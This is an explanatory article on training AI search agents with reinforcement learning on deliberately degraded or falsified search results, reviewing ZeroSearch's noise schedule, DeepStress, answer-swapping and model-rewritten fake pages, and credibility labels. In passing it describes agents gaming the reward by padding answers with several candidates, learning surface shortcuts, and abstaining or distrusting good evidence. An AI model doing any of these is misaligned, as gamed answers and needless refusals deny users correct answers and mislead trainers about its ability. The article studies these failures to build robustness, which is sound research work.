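# Training search agents on deliberately bad search results

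## What a search agent is, and what can be wrong with a document

A search agent is a language model that decides what to search for, reads the results, and decides when to answer. Developers often train such agents by reinforcement learning: the agent attempts many questions, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Much of this training happens away from the live web, where a second language model can replace the search engine and write the results. A trainer who controls that model can deliberately ask it for pages that are irrelevant, leave out the answer or state a false one. The trainer hopes that practising on these pages will help the agent cope with the same faults on the real web.

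### The loop and the score

*A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts search agents with retrieval-augmented generation, an older method in which a system typically fetches passages once and a model writes its answer from them. A search agent can search again if the results are poor.

Take an invented question: in what year did the cliff railway at Velmouth open? (There is no Velmouth. The right answer is 1894.) Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, trained an agent that would go about it like this:

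1. It writes out its reasoning: what it knows about the railway and what it lacks.
2. It writes a query between two markers. The surrounding program spots the markers, pauses the model and runs the search.
3. The program pastes the results into the text, and the model reads them and reasons again.
4. It writes another query or, if it has enough, a final answer.

The loop ends when the agent answers or uses up its allowance of actions.

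An outcome reward is a training score that depends only on whether the final answer matches the reference answer. Jin and colleagues used the simplest version, exact match, which gives 1 if the two strings agree and 0 if they don't. Training maximises the average reward, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the model's starting behaviour. One common method, group relative policy optimisation, compares several attempts at the same question. Each attempt's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four attempts at the Velmouth question produce 1894 twice and 1901 twice. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the right attempts get +1 and the wrong ones get −1. Training then raises the probability of what the agent wrote in the right attempts and lowers it for the wrong ones. Jin and colleagues exclude the retrieved text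 from this calculation because the agent did not write it and training on it can be destabilising.

This reward doesn't depend on how the agent found its answer. An attempt earns 1 whether it took 1894 from the town archive's record or from a carelessly written blog. An attempt that honestly concludes the evidence doesn't settle the question earns 0, the same as one that gives a wrong year.

### Why trainers leave the live web

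The usual reason is money. *SearchGym* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one pass over 30,000 questions, with eight attempts per question and three searches per attempt, takes about 720,000 calls and costs more than $500. *ZEROSEARCH* (Sun, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of about 64,000 Google queries at $586.70, compared with $17.70 to $70.80 for renting the processors to run a simulated search engine, a language model that writes the results itself. The prices per search implied by these two estimates differ by roughly a factor of ten, so the financial case depends a great deal on the supplier. At the lower price, the 64,000 live queries would cost around $45, which is less than the $70.80 for running the largest simulator.

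The better argument for a simulated engine is control over quality. Sun and colleagues point out that the quality of a live engine's results varies unpredictably, and that poor results early in training can stop the agent from understanding the task at all. A simulated engine can supply good and bad results in whatever proportion the trainer wants.

The other substitute is a frozen corpus, a fixed collection of documents that the agent searches instead of the web. Jin and colleagues used a 2018 snapshot of Wikipedia, and *EchoSpec* (2026), a later training method, uses the same 21 million passages. Searches are free and the documents never change. However, Zhang and colleagues trace unstable training to cases where the snapshot is out of date or disagrees with the reference answer. In those cases, the agent loses reward for reasoning correctly from what it read, or gains reward for making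 up an answer that happens to match. A frozen corpus can also contain too little distracting material. *REDSearcher* (2026) combines Wikipedia with saved web pages and treats a supply of such material as a design requirement.

### Six faults, one question

| Fault | What the agent finds | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | A page about cliff erosion in another county | Search again with a different query |
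| On topic but insufficient | A visitor guide with fares and opening hours but no year | Search again, more narrowly |
| False answer | A local-history blog that gives 1901 | Discount the claim and check it elsewhere |
| False answer repeated | Eight travel pages that give 1901 in different words | Look for the original and count it once |
| Source with a poor record | A site with a history of invented stories, which gives 1894 | Give the claim little weight and look for a better source |
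| Decisive page missing | Plenty about the railway, but no record of its opening | Abstain, once new queries stop turning up anything new |

An erosion page or a visitor guide is an unhelpful document because it lacks the information needed to answer, though it contains nothing false. The blog is a misleading document, which states a false answer as if it were true. Papers use the word "noisy" for different kinds of documents. Sun and colleagues use it for unhelpful ones. Their sample noisy results for a query about second place in the 2018 Tour de France include pages on prize money and on old time gaps, none of which names the rider. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) uses "noisy" for both irrelevant pages and low-quality ones. *RbFT* (2025) takes its noisy documents from far down the search ranking, for instance past the fiftieth result, and treats irrelevant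 and counterfactual documents as separate defects. An agent that is "robust to noise" in one of these senses may never have encountered a false page.

False pages also vary in how hard they are to detect. The simplest kind changes 1894 to 1901 and leaves the rest alone. *Worse than Zero-shot?* (2025) uses "misleading" only for subtler documents, which contain partial truths but distort by selective framing or omission. Suppose the Velmouth railway closed for rebuilding and reopened in 1901 with a ceremony. A page that describes the ceremony but never mentions the earlier line can be accurate in every sentence and still lead the agent to the wrong year. Checking each sentence won't expose the problem, so the agent has to find the primary evidence, the passage that settles the question.

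One way to decide when the agent should give up is to check whether the passages it has found are sufficient. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a set of passages sufficient if some plausible answer follows from the information in it, even if that answer is false. The blog that gives 1901 is sufficient on its own, but if a second page gives 1894 and nothing helps to choose between them, the two together are not. A check for sufficiency therefore catches the visitor guide but misses a false page that appears alone.

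Abstaining also has a drawback, because an agent that never answered without a decisive page would lose some correct answers. Joren and colleagues judged the passages insufficient for 55.4% of the questions they sampled from MuSiQue, a test whose questions require several linked facts. Yet across their datasets, leading models answered correctly 35–62% of the time when the passages were insufficient. Memory explains part of this, but some of the effect remained after they removed the questions that the models could answer without any passages.

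A source's poor record is the fault most easily misread, because an unreliable site can be right. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) uses a simulated search engine that can vary relevance, factual accuracy and apparent trustworthiness separately. For untrustworthy pages, it took domain names from a list of misleading and fake sites and had a model write text to match. The agent from *Search-R1* stayed between 78% and 80% correct whatever share of its pages looked disreputable, and its abstention rate did not clearly change. The agent was probably blind to credibility, but ignoring the warning signs did not reduce its accuracy because the content of those pages was accurate.

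Models without search training respond to the source of a claim. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models conflicting claims about fictional people and places. The models generally favoured government sources over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals, but repeating the less favoured source's claim could reverse the preference.

### Eight pages against one

Hypothetical numbers can illustrate how much repetition should count. Suppose the only possible answers are 1894 (A) and 1901 (B), and they are equally likely at first. The town archive's record, a primary source that is right 90% of the time, gives A. Eight travel pages, each right 60% of the time, give B.

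The archive's record multiplies the odds on A by 0.9/0.1 = 9. Each travel page multiplies the odds on B by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. If the eight writers worked independently, their pages together multiply the odds on B by 1.5⁸, or about 25.6. The odds on B are then 25.6/9, or about 2.85 to 1, and the probability of B is about 74%. If instead all eight pages copy one page, together they multiply the odds on B by 1.5 only once. The odds on A are then 9/1.5 = 6 to 1, and the probability of A is about 86%.

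The agent reads the same nine pages in both cases. The answer depends on a fact about where the pages came from, which may not appear on any of them.

Real pages will often fall somewhere between independence and copying. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) describes a formula that counts each of m sources with a shared origin as 1/[1 + ρ(m − 1)] of a source, where ρ is 0 for full independence and 1 for pure copies. With a ρ of only about 0.07, the eight travel pages have the combined weight of 5.4 independent pages and exactly cancel the archive. Sources can also be dependent without copying each other. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that several AI agents that draw on the same corpus or the same upstream tool may supply much less independent information than one would expect from their number.

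Copying is common enough to matter. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) linked 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles to a near-copy at another outlet, and treats that figure as a lower bound. The paper also tested language models on false claims about invented people. Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) accepted 6% of the claims when shown a single report and 71% when shown three identical reprints from different outlets. For phi4 (14 billion), the share rose from 21% to 90%. Adding a note that all the reports reprinted one wire story made no significant difference for either model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the same note, accepted none of the false claims.

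So a strong model can apply the discount when given the provenance, but working out the provenance is much harder. Matching text doesn't reliably reveal it. Metales and colleagues' detector linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but none of the 200 articles that a language model had reworded. The literature on training calls such reworded copies "echoes", meaning paraphrased pages that repeat a single unsupported claim, whether true or false.

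### Four things the agent may have learned

If an agent scores better after practice on bad pages, it may have learned to filter for relevance, so that it skips the erosion page and reads on. It may have learned persistence, and now tries a fourth query where it used to stop at two. It may have learned discernment, which means believing reliable documents more than unreliable ones, so that it gives the archive a lot of weight and the blog only a little. Or it may have learned blanket distrust, and now treats the archive and the blog with equal suspicion.

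The results from *DeepStress* show that an agent can be better at filtering than at discernment. SpiqaDR, a 3-billion-parameter model, abstained on 38.0% of questions when every page was irrelevant, but on only 15.2% when every page was on topic and false. Another agent, DR-Tulu, gave wrong answers 33.8% of the time with irrelevant pages and 59.1% with false ones. Rousseau and colleagues conclude that irrelevant pages are easier to reject. An agent trained only on unhelpful documents may therefore learn filtering without learning discernment.

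A test with only bad pages can't distinguish a discerning agent from one that distrusts everything, because an agent that refuses to answer anything will never repeat a false claim. The difference shows only on good pages, where the distrustful agent declines to say 1894 even with the archive's record in front of it. Like an agent that believes both the archive and the blog, it can't tell which source is reliable.

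Rousseau and colleagues build this into their scoring. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong answer 0. If the agent abstains or uses up its allowed searches, it scores 1 minus the reliability of the evidence. Reliability is the share of pages that are trustworthy, times the share that are relevant, times the share that are factual. An agent that always abstains therefore scores between 0, when the evidence is fully reliable, and 1, when it is worthless.

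Even so, an agent's score on the most degraded pages should be read alongside its results on good ones. GPT-5-mini at high reasoning effort had the best score of all 12 systems on the most degraded pages, 0.96, while the *Search-R1* agent scored 0.37. On entirely good pages the order reversed, with GPT-5-mini correct on 63% of questions and the *Search-R1* agent on 80%. Distrust of the pages may not be the reason, or not the main one, because GPT-5-mini used up all 100 permitted searches without answering in 32% of its runs on good pages. An agent that fails to stop searching gives the same blank answer as one that distrusts what it finds, and only the record of its searches can show which happened.

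Training can also make an agent refuse more often. When Joren and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 3 with information about whether its passages were sufficient to answer the question, it abstained more often and gave fewer correct answers.

Manufactured pages can also carry signs that they were manufactured. Rousseau and colleagues describe some of the warning signs on their untrustworthy pages as almost caricatural. An agent trained on pages like these could do well by relying on a shortcut, a surface feature that predicts the right response in training but not elsewhere, such as a type of domain name or a breathless tone. It would then pass any test that the same simulator generated. But the shortcut would not help it catch the Velmouth blogger's misreading of a date on a plaque, because he writes in an ordinary tone on an ordinary site. This leaves open whether practice on manufactured faults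 carries over to faults the simulator never produced.

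## ZeroSearch and its schedule for degrading search results

ZeroSearch trains a search agent on results that a language model writes, and makes those results worse as training goes on. Sun and colleagues found that agents trained this way did slightly better on Google than agents trained on Google itself. The experiments don't support the conclusion that practice on bad results taught the agents to judge what they read. The bad results mostly leave the answer out, so the agent's best response is to search again. And because every ZeroSearch agent met some bad results, it's impossible to tell from these runs how much the bad results helped.

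### Building the simulator

Sun and colleagues prompted a language model to answer questions by searching with a real engine over several turns, and kept each query with the documents it returned. A language model then judged whether each document contained enough information to answer its query. They used these labelled pairs to fine-tune three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an open model family from Alibaba, to simulate the search engine by writing both "useful" documents, which contain enough information, and "noisy" ones, which don't. The simulator's parameters stay fixed while the agent trains, so the simulator never adapts to the agent's weaknesses.

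The simulator's prompt appears in its training data, released as the *SimulationTuning dataset*. The prompt tells the model to act as the Google search engine and asks for five documents of about 30 words each. It includes the agent's query, the question the agent is trying to answer, and the correct answer. Requests for good and bad results differ only in one word, "useful" or "noisy", which appears in three places.

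Putting the answer in the prompt lets a model with 3 billion parameters simulate results about facts it may not have memorized, such as who came second in a particular cycling race. But it also makes the results depend less on the query. A real search engine works only from the query, so a careless query usually fails. The simulator has the answer whatever the agent types, so it can return useful results for a query that would have found nothing on the real web.

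The documents imitate the snippets on a results page, and even break off mid-sentence. They have no field for an address, author or date. A publisher's name sometimes appears in the text (one snippet mentions a reporter at ESPN), but only by chance. In the Velmouth example, the agent would see one line giving 1894 and another giving 1901, usually with nothing to show which came from the town archive and which from the blog. It is hard to see how an agent could learn to weigh sources from such documents.

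### What the labels cover

Of the first 20 complete rows in the *SimulationTuning dataset*, 14 are labeled noisy and six useful. The labels are coarser than the description of the method suggests, because each row has a single label for a set of five documents, even though the judge assessed documents one at a time.

Two of the 14 noisy sets contain the correct answer. One of them was returned for a question about which show a Russian ballroom dancer appeared on, and three of its five snippets name the show, *Strictly Come Dancing*. The query had paired the dancer with a different programme, *Dancing on Ice*. This may be why the set was labelled noisy, since the judge compared documents with the query, whereas the agent's reward depends on the question.

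Conversely, some "useful" snippets are wrong or off topic. One says the Brooklyn Dodgers moved to Los Angeles in 1958, while the reference answer is 1957. For a query about who won Missouri's 1984 election for governor, four of the five "useful" snippets are about something else.

None of the 14 noisy sets gives a false answer to the question as its writer meant it, though a few come close by accident. For example, one question is about when the eighteenth episode of *Empire*'s fourth season aired. Two snippets give 21 April for an eighteenth episode, but that episode is from the sixth season. An agent that overlooked the season would get the date wrong, but it could avoid the mistake by reading carefully, without having to judge the source.

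In many of these rows, the query caused the bad results. One query looks for the voice cast of a *Simpsons* episode under *South Park*. Another asks about William Wyler's 86th birthday when the question concerns Walt Disney. A better query would probably have fixed both. During the agent's training, however, a random draw determines whether the results are bad, so even a good query can return the kind of results that normally follow a bad one. Rewording the query may then do little more than trigger another draw.

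### The noise schedule

At training step i, the simulator returns noisy documents with probability

p_i = p_s + ((b^(i/m) − 1)/(b − 1)) × (p_e − p_s)

where p_s is the noise rate at the start, p_e is the rate at the end, m is the total number of steps, and b sets the shape of the curve. With b just above 1 the rate rises in almost a straight line. Larger values keep it low for longer and then raise it faster. The default is 4. Here is the calculation for a run of 200 steps in which the noise rate goes from 0 to 0.75:

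| Step | 4^(i/200) | Share of the rise completed | Noise rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0% | 0 |
| 50 | 1.41 | 14% | 0.10 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 33% | 0.25 |
| 150 | 2.83 | 61% | 0.46 |
| 200 | 4.00 | 100% | 0.75 |

A linear schedule would have reached 0.375 by step 100. The schedule starts slowly so the agent can learn to call the search engine and format an answer while most results are still good. Sun and colleagues expect the harder results later to strengthen its reasoning.

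ZeroSearch used a different range for each of the three models it trained. Two are from the Qwen family, and the third is Meta's open model LLaMA-3.2-3B. The last column shows the formula's average value over the whole run.

| Agent | Starting rate | Final rate | Average over the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0 | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

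The final noise rate can overstate how much noise an agent sees during training. The 7-billion-parameter agent finishes at a rate of 0.75, but if it searches equally often throughout the run, about seven in ten of its searches would return useful documents. For the smaller Qwen agent, nine in ten would. LLaMA-3.2-3B, which is about the same size as the smaller Qwen agent, gets more than three times as much noise on average.

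### The reward and the masked text

The agent's reward is an F1 score, which measures how much its answer overlaps with the reference answer. A program computes the score by doubling the number of words the two answers share and dividing by their combined word count. If the reference answer is "1894", then "1894" scores 1 and "in 1894" scores 2/3. As under exact match, "I don't know" scores 0.

Sun and colleagues dropped exact match because, in early experiments, the agent learned to write very long answers that were more likely to include the right one. A strict exact match would score such answers 0, which suggests they used a looser version that accepted any answer containing the reference. F1 removes most of the incentive to write long answers, since a list of ten years that includes 1894 scores only 2/11, or about 0.18. But a short list can still score better than a guess. If the agent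 has correctly narrowed the answer to 1894 or 1901, writing "1894 1901" scores 2/3 for certain, while picking one at random scores 0.5 on average.

The final tests are stricter than the training reward. An answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches a reference answer after a program standardizes the formatting.

Like *Search-R1*, *ZeroSearch* masks the document text so that the agent isn't trained on it. Without the mask, training became unstable and LLaMA-3.2-3B's average score fell from 36.07 to 34.53. *ZeroSearch* doesn't reward correct format, because the agents followed the format anyway.

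### Results on Google

The agents trained on Natural Questions, where most questions ask for a single fact, and HotpotQA, where questions require several linked facts. They were then tested on those two sets and five others. At test time, every agent searched Google and read five results per search. For comparison, Sun and colleagues also trained *Search-R1* agents on Google with the same F1 reward. The scores below are average percentages of correct answers over the seven tests. "Instruct" models have been trained to follow instructions, unlike "base" models.

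| Starting model | ZeroSearch | *Search-R1*, trained on Google |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B base | 40.93 | 39.51 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B instruct | 39.08 | 38.17 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B base | 34.47 | 32.81 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B instruct | 31.70 | 28.13 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B base | 36.07 | 34.21 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B instruct | 30.98 | 30.48 |

The gaps are small, but ZeroSearch is ahead in all six rows, and that consistency is more persuasive than any single gap. Nearly all the trained agents' scores are multiples of 0.2, as they would be if each test had 500 questions. The exception is Bamboogle, a small set of multi-step questions, where scores are multiples of 1/72, which suggests only 72 questions. If those counts are right, each seven-test average has a standard error of about one point. Asking both agents the same questions cancels some of that error, but variation between training runs adds to it, and there is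 only one score for each setting.

The lead also varies by test. The 7-billion-parameter base agent beats its Google-trained counterpart by 5.0 points on TriviaQA and 5.8 on PopQA, two sets of single-fact questions. Across the other five tests it is slightly behind, at 31.95 against 32.11. The results support the claim that a simulated engine can replace Google in training with no visible loss of accuracy, but the evidence that it is better than Google is much weaker.

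The size and training of the simulator matter too. Using Qwen-2.5-3B base as the agent, Sun and colleagues compared simulators they had fine-tuned with simulators they had only prompted:

| Simulator size | Prompted only | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 29.44 | 30.47 |
| 7 billion | 31.39 | 33.53 |
| 14 billion | 31.50 | 34.47 |

The same agent scored 8.82 before any training and 32.81 after training on Google. Even the weakest simulator produced most of the improvement, which suggests that much of what the agent learns is the basic skill of searching. Compared with training on Google, training on the smallest fine-tuned simulator gave a score 2.3 points lower, the middle one gave roughly the same score, and the largest gave a higher one. Fine-tuning the simulator raised the agent's score by 1.0 point at the smallest size and 3.0 at the largest.

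Sun and colleagues attribute the gains from size partly to larger simulators separating useful documents from noisy ones more clearly, which gives the schedule more control over what the agent reads. Training with the simulator may also beat training with Google because the simulator is given the answer to each question. Google may return nothing useful for a reasonable query, but the simulator can use the answer whenever the random draw calls for a useful document, so good searches are rewarded more reliably.

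### Order or dose?

To test whether the schedule helps, Sun and colleagues trained two agents with the noise rate fixed at 0.5 throughout. Both models did better with the schedule. Qwen-2.5-3B averaged 34.47 with the schedule and 32.59 with the fixed rate, and LLaMA-3.2-3B averaged 36.07 with the schedule and 34.84 without it. The researchers conclude that going from easy to hard works better than mixing easy and hard at random.

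However, the comparison changes the amount of noise as well as its order. The schedule for Qwen-2.5-3B averages 0.10 and never goes above 0.25, so the agent with the fixed rate had about five times as much noise. The schedule for LLaMA-3.2-3B averages 0.35 and reaches 0.5 only on the last step. At practically every point in training, the scheduled agent read better results than the fixed-rate agent, so having less noise overall explains the scores as well as having noise that rises during training.

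The sizes of the two gaps slightly support the dose explanation. The gap is 1.88 points for Qwen-2.5-3B, where the doses differ fivefold, and 1.23 for LLaMA-3.2-3B, where they are much closer. Two comparisons aren't enough to confirm this, especially as nearly half of LLaMA's gap comes from Bamboogle, where the 4.17-point difference is three questions if the set has 72. The choice of training algorithm changed scores by a similar amount. Qwen-2.5-3B scored 34.47 with REINFORCE (the simplest of the three tested), 33.17 with group relative policy optimisation, and 32.67 with proximal policy optimisation.

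A fairer test would give the agent the same number of bad results in a different order. A trainer could shuffle the schedule's 200 noise rates or, for a sharper test, reverse them. If the rising schedule still produced a better agent, the improvement would be due to the order.

The more important missing run is one with no noise. Sun and colleagues report none in the paper or on its project page, so the value of the bad results is unknown. The agents trained on Google can't serve as a noise-free comparison, because Google also returns bad results, at a rate nobody measured. The missing run matters especially for Qwen-2.5-3B, because nine in ten of its results were meant to be useful, and its good score may show only that a mostly clean simulator works. Noise could have mattered most for Qwen-2.5-7B, whose noise rate climbs to 0.75, but the fixed-rate comparison doesn't include that model.

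### Why this noise rewards persistence

The samples that Sun and colleagues print from the finished simulator show more clearly than the word "noisy" what the agent practises on. One question asks for the sequel to Caleb Carr's novel *The Alienist*, which is *The Angel of Darkness*. The noisy results mention the television adaptation, describe the novel's setting in 1896, explain what an alienist is, and advertise a place to stream the series. None names the sequel or offers a different book in its place. The noisy results for second place in the 2018 Tour de France also omit the answer without giving a wrong one, though they contain some invented cycling history, including an unnamed Swiss rider who wins both the Giro d'Italia and the Tour.

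An agent that accepts everything it reads loses very little reward on pages like these. Accepting the invented Swiss champion as real has no effect on the reward, because the question is about something else. The agent loses reward when it answers before finding the answer, so the useful skill is to detect that the answer is missing and search again, which combines relevance filtering with persistence. Nothing in the samples would lead the agent to doubt a page that does offer an answer. If anything, training encourages it to trust such pages, because a plausible answer in the results is usually right and the agent earns its reward by copying it.

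How much persistence pays depends on when the program makes the random draw. Suppose it draws afresh for each search. At the 7-billion-parameter agent's final noise rate of 0.75, the chance of having seen at least one useful set after n searches is 1 − 0.75ⁿ:

| Searches | Chance of at least one useful set |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 44% |
| 3 | 58% |
| 4 | 68% |

Going from one search to four nearly triples the chance. For Qwen-2.5-3B, whose noise rate never passes 0.25, a second search raises it to at least 94%, and further searches add little. If the program instead drew once for each attempt at a question, every search in that attempt would have the same noise, so searching again would not improve the chance. A trainer who copies the method should choose between these options deliberately, since the written noise schedule is the same for both.

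An agent can also handle noisy pages by ignoring them and recalling the answer from memory. Late in training, when three in four results were noisy, an agent could earn some reward this way. When Sun and colleagues trained agents to reason without any search, the 7-billion-parameter base model averaged 27.17.

The agents had an incentive to become more persistent, but it is less clear whether they did. For LLaMA-3.2-3B, the number of turns per question dropped early on, as the agent stopped making pointless calls, then rose together with the reward and levelled off. If the agent had been searching more to make up for the extra noise, the number should have kept rising until the end. But the rise might have been too small to show on a graph. If each search is a fresh draw, the average number needed to get one useful set of results goes from about 1.7 to 2 over the last quarter of the run.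 The estimate of training costs assumes 200 steps with a batch of 64 and five attempts each, which makes 64,000 attempts if the batch counts questions. It also includes about 64,000 searches, or one per attempt. If that figure is a real count and not a round number for budgeting, the agent seldom searched twice and had little practice at persisting.

The printed example of a successful search fits the persistence account. Asked where Clara Novello's father was born, the agent gets five snippets that don't give his birthplace. One names him as Vincent Novello, so the agent searches for where Vincent was born. Three of the new snippets give London, and another gives Genoa for a namesake born about 1823. The agent correctly answers London. It had to follow a clue and keep two people apart, but it didn't have to decide which page to trust. Choosing the most frequent city would also have worked,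 though eight copied travel pages would mislead an agent with that habit.

### False statements in the useful pages

The simulator does write false statements, mostly in results that were meant to be useful. One "useful" snippet for the Tour de France question correctly places Tom Dumoulin second but places Geraint Thomas, who won the race, third. For *The Alienist*, one useful snippet dates the novel *The Angel of Darkness* to 2018 and another dates it to 1994, but it was published in 1997.

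The prompt explains the pattern. It supplies the correct answer, so the simulator tends to get that right, and the simulator, a fairly small model, fills in the rest of the page from memory. If the question had been who came third, the same snippet would have been misleading despite its "useful" label. But the reward depends only on who came second, so the error doesn't affect it, and an agent that trusted the whole page would do as well in training as one that trusted only the part it could confirm.

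A trainer who wants false claims in the search results can't rely on these accidents, because the noise schedule doesn't control how often they occur and nothing records where they are. They are most likely to matter on questions with several linked facts, because the prompt contains only the final answer. An invented fact at an intermediate step could send the agent after the wrong person or place.

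All the tests used ordinary Google results, so they would not have revealed an agent that believes false claims. Google returns plenty of irrelevant snippets, so the scores did partly reflect the agents' ability to filter results and search again. But Sun and colleagues never made the results worse at test time, either by removing the answer more often or by adding a false one, and only later work has tested the released agent on false claims. A direct test of the schedule would compare how much accuracy two agents lose, one trained with noise and one without, when their search results are degraded by the same amount.

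## Writing documents that mislead

Each way of making a false page tends to leave its own shortcut for an agent to learn. Here is how three common methods might treat one sentence about the Velmouth railway:

| Method | What the agent reads | What gives the page away |
|---|---|---|
| None (true page) | Work on the railway began in 1891 and it opened three years later, in 1894. | |
| Swap the answer | Work on the railway began in 1891 and it opened three years later, in 1901. | The dates don't add up |
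| Have a model write the page | After a decade of delays, the railway finally welcomed its first passengers in 1901. | The prose of a language model |
| Attach a label | Low credibility: The railway opened in 1901. | The label |

### Swapping the answer

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, wrote a program that finds the answer in a true passage and replaces it throughout. For a question about who the United States fought in the First World War, the program altered the passage so that the country declares war on Taiwan in 1917. The program handles answers that are people, dates, numbers, organisations or places. By default, it picks a random replacement of the same type from the answers to other questions.

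"Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering" addresses models that recite remembered answers and ignore the passage they are given. It does not aim to teach models to doubt the passage. It changes the reference answer along with the passage, so when "Taiwan" replaces "Germany" in a passage about whom the United States fought in World War I, the model is right only if it answers "Taiwan". The paper measures recitation by taking the answers that match either the old or the new version and calculating the share that match the old one.

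Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned T5, a language model from Google, on Natural Questions plus altered copies amounting to a quarter of the original set. Compared with training on the original set alone, this taught the model to rely more on the page it was given, cutting the ratio from 27.1% to 1.9% on test questions whose answers also appeared in the training data. On unaltered test questions with new answers, accuracy rose from 32.9% to 40.0%.

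A trainer could use the same Taiwan passage to teach the reverse by keeping "Germany" as the reference answer. But if the altered passage is all the agent can find, it can earn the reward only by remembering the answer, which doesn't help with questions it has never seen. To teach the agent to check claims, the trainer has to make sure another search can find an accurate page.

However, *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found that recitation was uncommon in a reader trained on several passages at once, with a ratio below 3.6% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on TriviaQA. For such a reader, the more pressing danger is relying on a false page.

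Swapped pages are also fairly poor fakes. Human graders found 84% of standard swaps grammatical, compared with 98% of the original passages. The figure fell to 16% when Longpre and colleagues deliberately used the wrong type of answer. When a name replaced a number, the model kept to its remembered answer at least 83% of the time on questions close to its training data. An agent can reject a page with the wrong type of answer without weighing any evidence.

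### Having a model write the page

Hong, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Why So Gullible?*, kept the true answer as the reference, so their training does reward doubt. They used a model that reads five retrieved pages and added a small classifier that marks each page as original or altered. They trained the two together so that what the classifier learns can influence the answer.

Hong and colleagues started with pages in which they had swapped a detail for a false one, and found that in 27.5% of a sample the new detail did not fit its context. In one page, the founder of Victoria's Secret changes from Roy Raymond to Patrick Denham, but his wife is still Gaye Raymond. They warned that a model could use such inconsistencies as a shortcut for spotting altered pages.

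They then had language models rewrite the pages, using GPT-3.5-turbo for the training pages and GPT-4, a stronger model, for the test pages. They told the models to keep each page relevant to the question and about the same length, but to remove its support for the true answer. In a sample checked by hand, 45% of the rewrites were minor edits around a new answer and 22% changed most of the page. None of the sampled rewrites had the mismatches that spoiled the swaps.

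The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 256 questions from Natural Questions, with and without the classifier:

| Share of pages altered | Swapped: reader alone | Swapped: with classifier | Rewritten: reader alone | Rewritten: with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| 15% | 44.5 | 51.6 | 50.8 | 52.0 |
| 25% | 41.8 | 43.0 | 39.1 | 41.4 |
| 35% | 28.1 | 38.3 | 28.5 | 30.1 |

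The average gain was 4.7 points on swapped pages and 1.3 on rewritten ones. The 1.3-point gain is about three questions, so it could be chance. The same comparison on TriviaQA gave a more convincing gain of 5.6 points.

The classifier was about equally good at spotting both kinds. When a quarter of the pages were altered, at least 95% of the pages it flagged were altered ones, and it missed a little over a third of the altered pages. So the smaller gain on rewritten pages doesn't seem to come from worse detection. Apparently, a false page can still affect a model's answer even when the model recognises it as false.

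Hong and colleagues trained their classifier on swapped pages from Natural Questions and found that it also helped on swapped pages from TriviaQA. They took this as evidence that it wasn't relying on shortcuts, but the result doesn't show that. The same program altered both sets, so a classifier that had only learned to spot clumsy swaps would have transferred just as well.

Their other transfer test is more informative, because it changes how the false pages are made. They trained classifiers on swaps, on rewrites and on both, and concluded that a classifier must train on both to handle both. A classifier with a general ability to judge claims shouldn't need to train on each type.

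Rewriting also introduces its own giveaway, because only the false pages have passed through a language model. A classifier can therefore score well by detecting machine-written prose. An agent that learned to do the same would distrust a lot of good evidence on the real web, where people use the same models to write accurate pages. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their rewritten pages may still carry artificial patterns.

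### Attaching a credibility label

A trainer can also tell the model which pages to believe. In *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) put a label of "high", "medium" or "low" credibility before each passage and trained models to take the label into account. They gave GPT-3.5 the labelled passages and the correct answer, and it wrote an explanation that referred to the labels. They then fine-tuned LLaMA-2 and Mistral models to produce such explanations. They report about 15,000 training examples, but their breakdown by dataset adds up to 27,440.

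A retrieval program assigned the training labels according to how well each passage matched the question, regardless of who wrote it. "High credibility" therefore meant "relevant", and a false passage that closely matched the question would have been labeled "high credibility".

The labels do reflect the source in one of the tests, which mixes real news with fake articles written by language models. Each question has four options. With three in four articles fake, the scores were:

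| Model | Correct, with labels |
|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, no extra training | 21.3% |
| LLaMA-2-7B, trained on the same questions without labels or explanations | 38.3% |
| LLaMA-2-7B, trained with labels and explanations | 44.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, no extra training | 31.5% |
| Mistral-7B, trained with labels and explanations | 61.3% |

The Mistral result is impressive, but most of LLaMA's improvement came from ordinary training on the questions. The appendix lists an even higher score after that training, about 42%. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the labels from that of the explanations, because Pan and colleagues added both at once. The explanations may matter a good deal. On 2WikiMHQA, a test with several linked facts, Vicuna-7B without further training scored 26.6% when given labels and 50.6% when the prompt also asked it to reason through the documents and their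 credibility.

In the news test, every fake article gets a "low" label, so discarding the low-labelled articles should leave only real news. Yet with those articles discarded, ChatGPT scored 29.1% and the untrained LLaMA-2-7B 19.2%, when guessing would score 25%. Perhaps the real article often had a low label too, because it matched the question poorly, or perhaps the models failed for reasons unrelated to fake news. Either way, the scores are an unreliable measure of how well a model resists false claims.

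A model trained this way needs accurate labels to perform well. When Pan and colleagues replaced the retrieval program's labels with correct ones, their 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model's score on MuSiQue rose from 34.0% to 62.6%. Pages on the live web don't come with such labels, so somebody still has to judge them.

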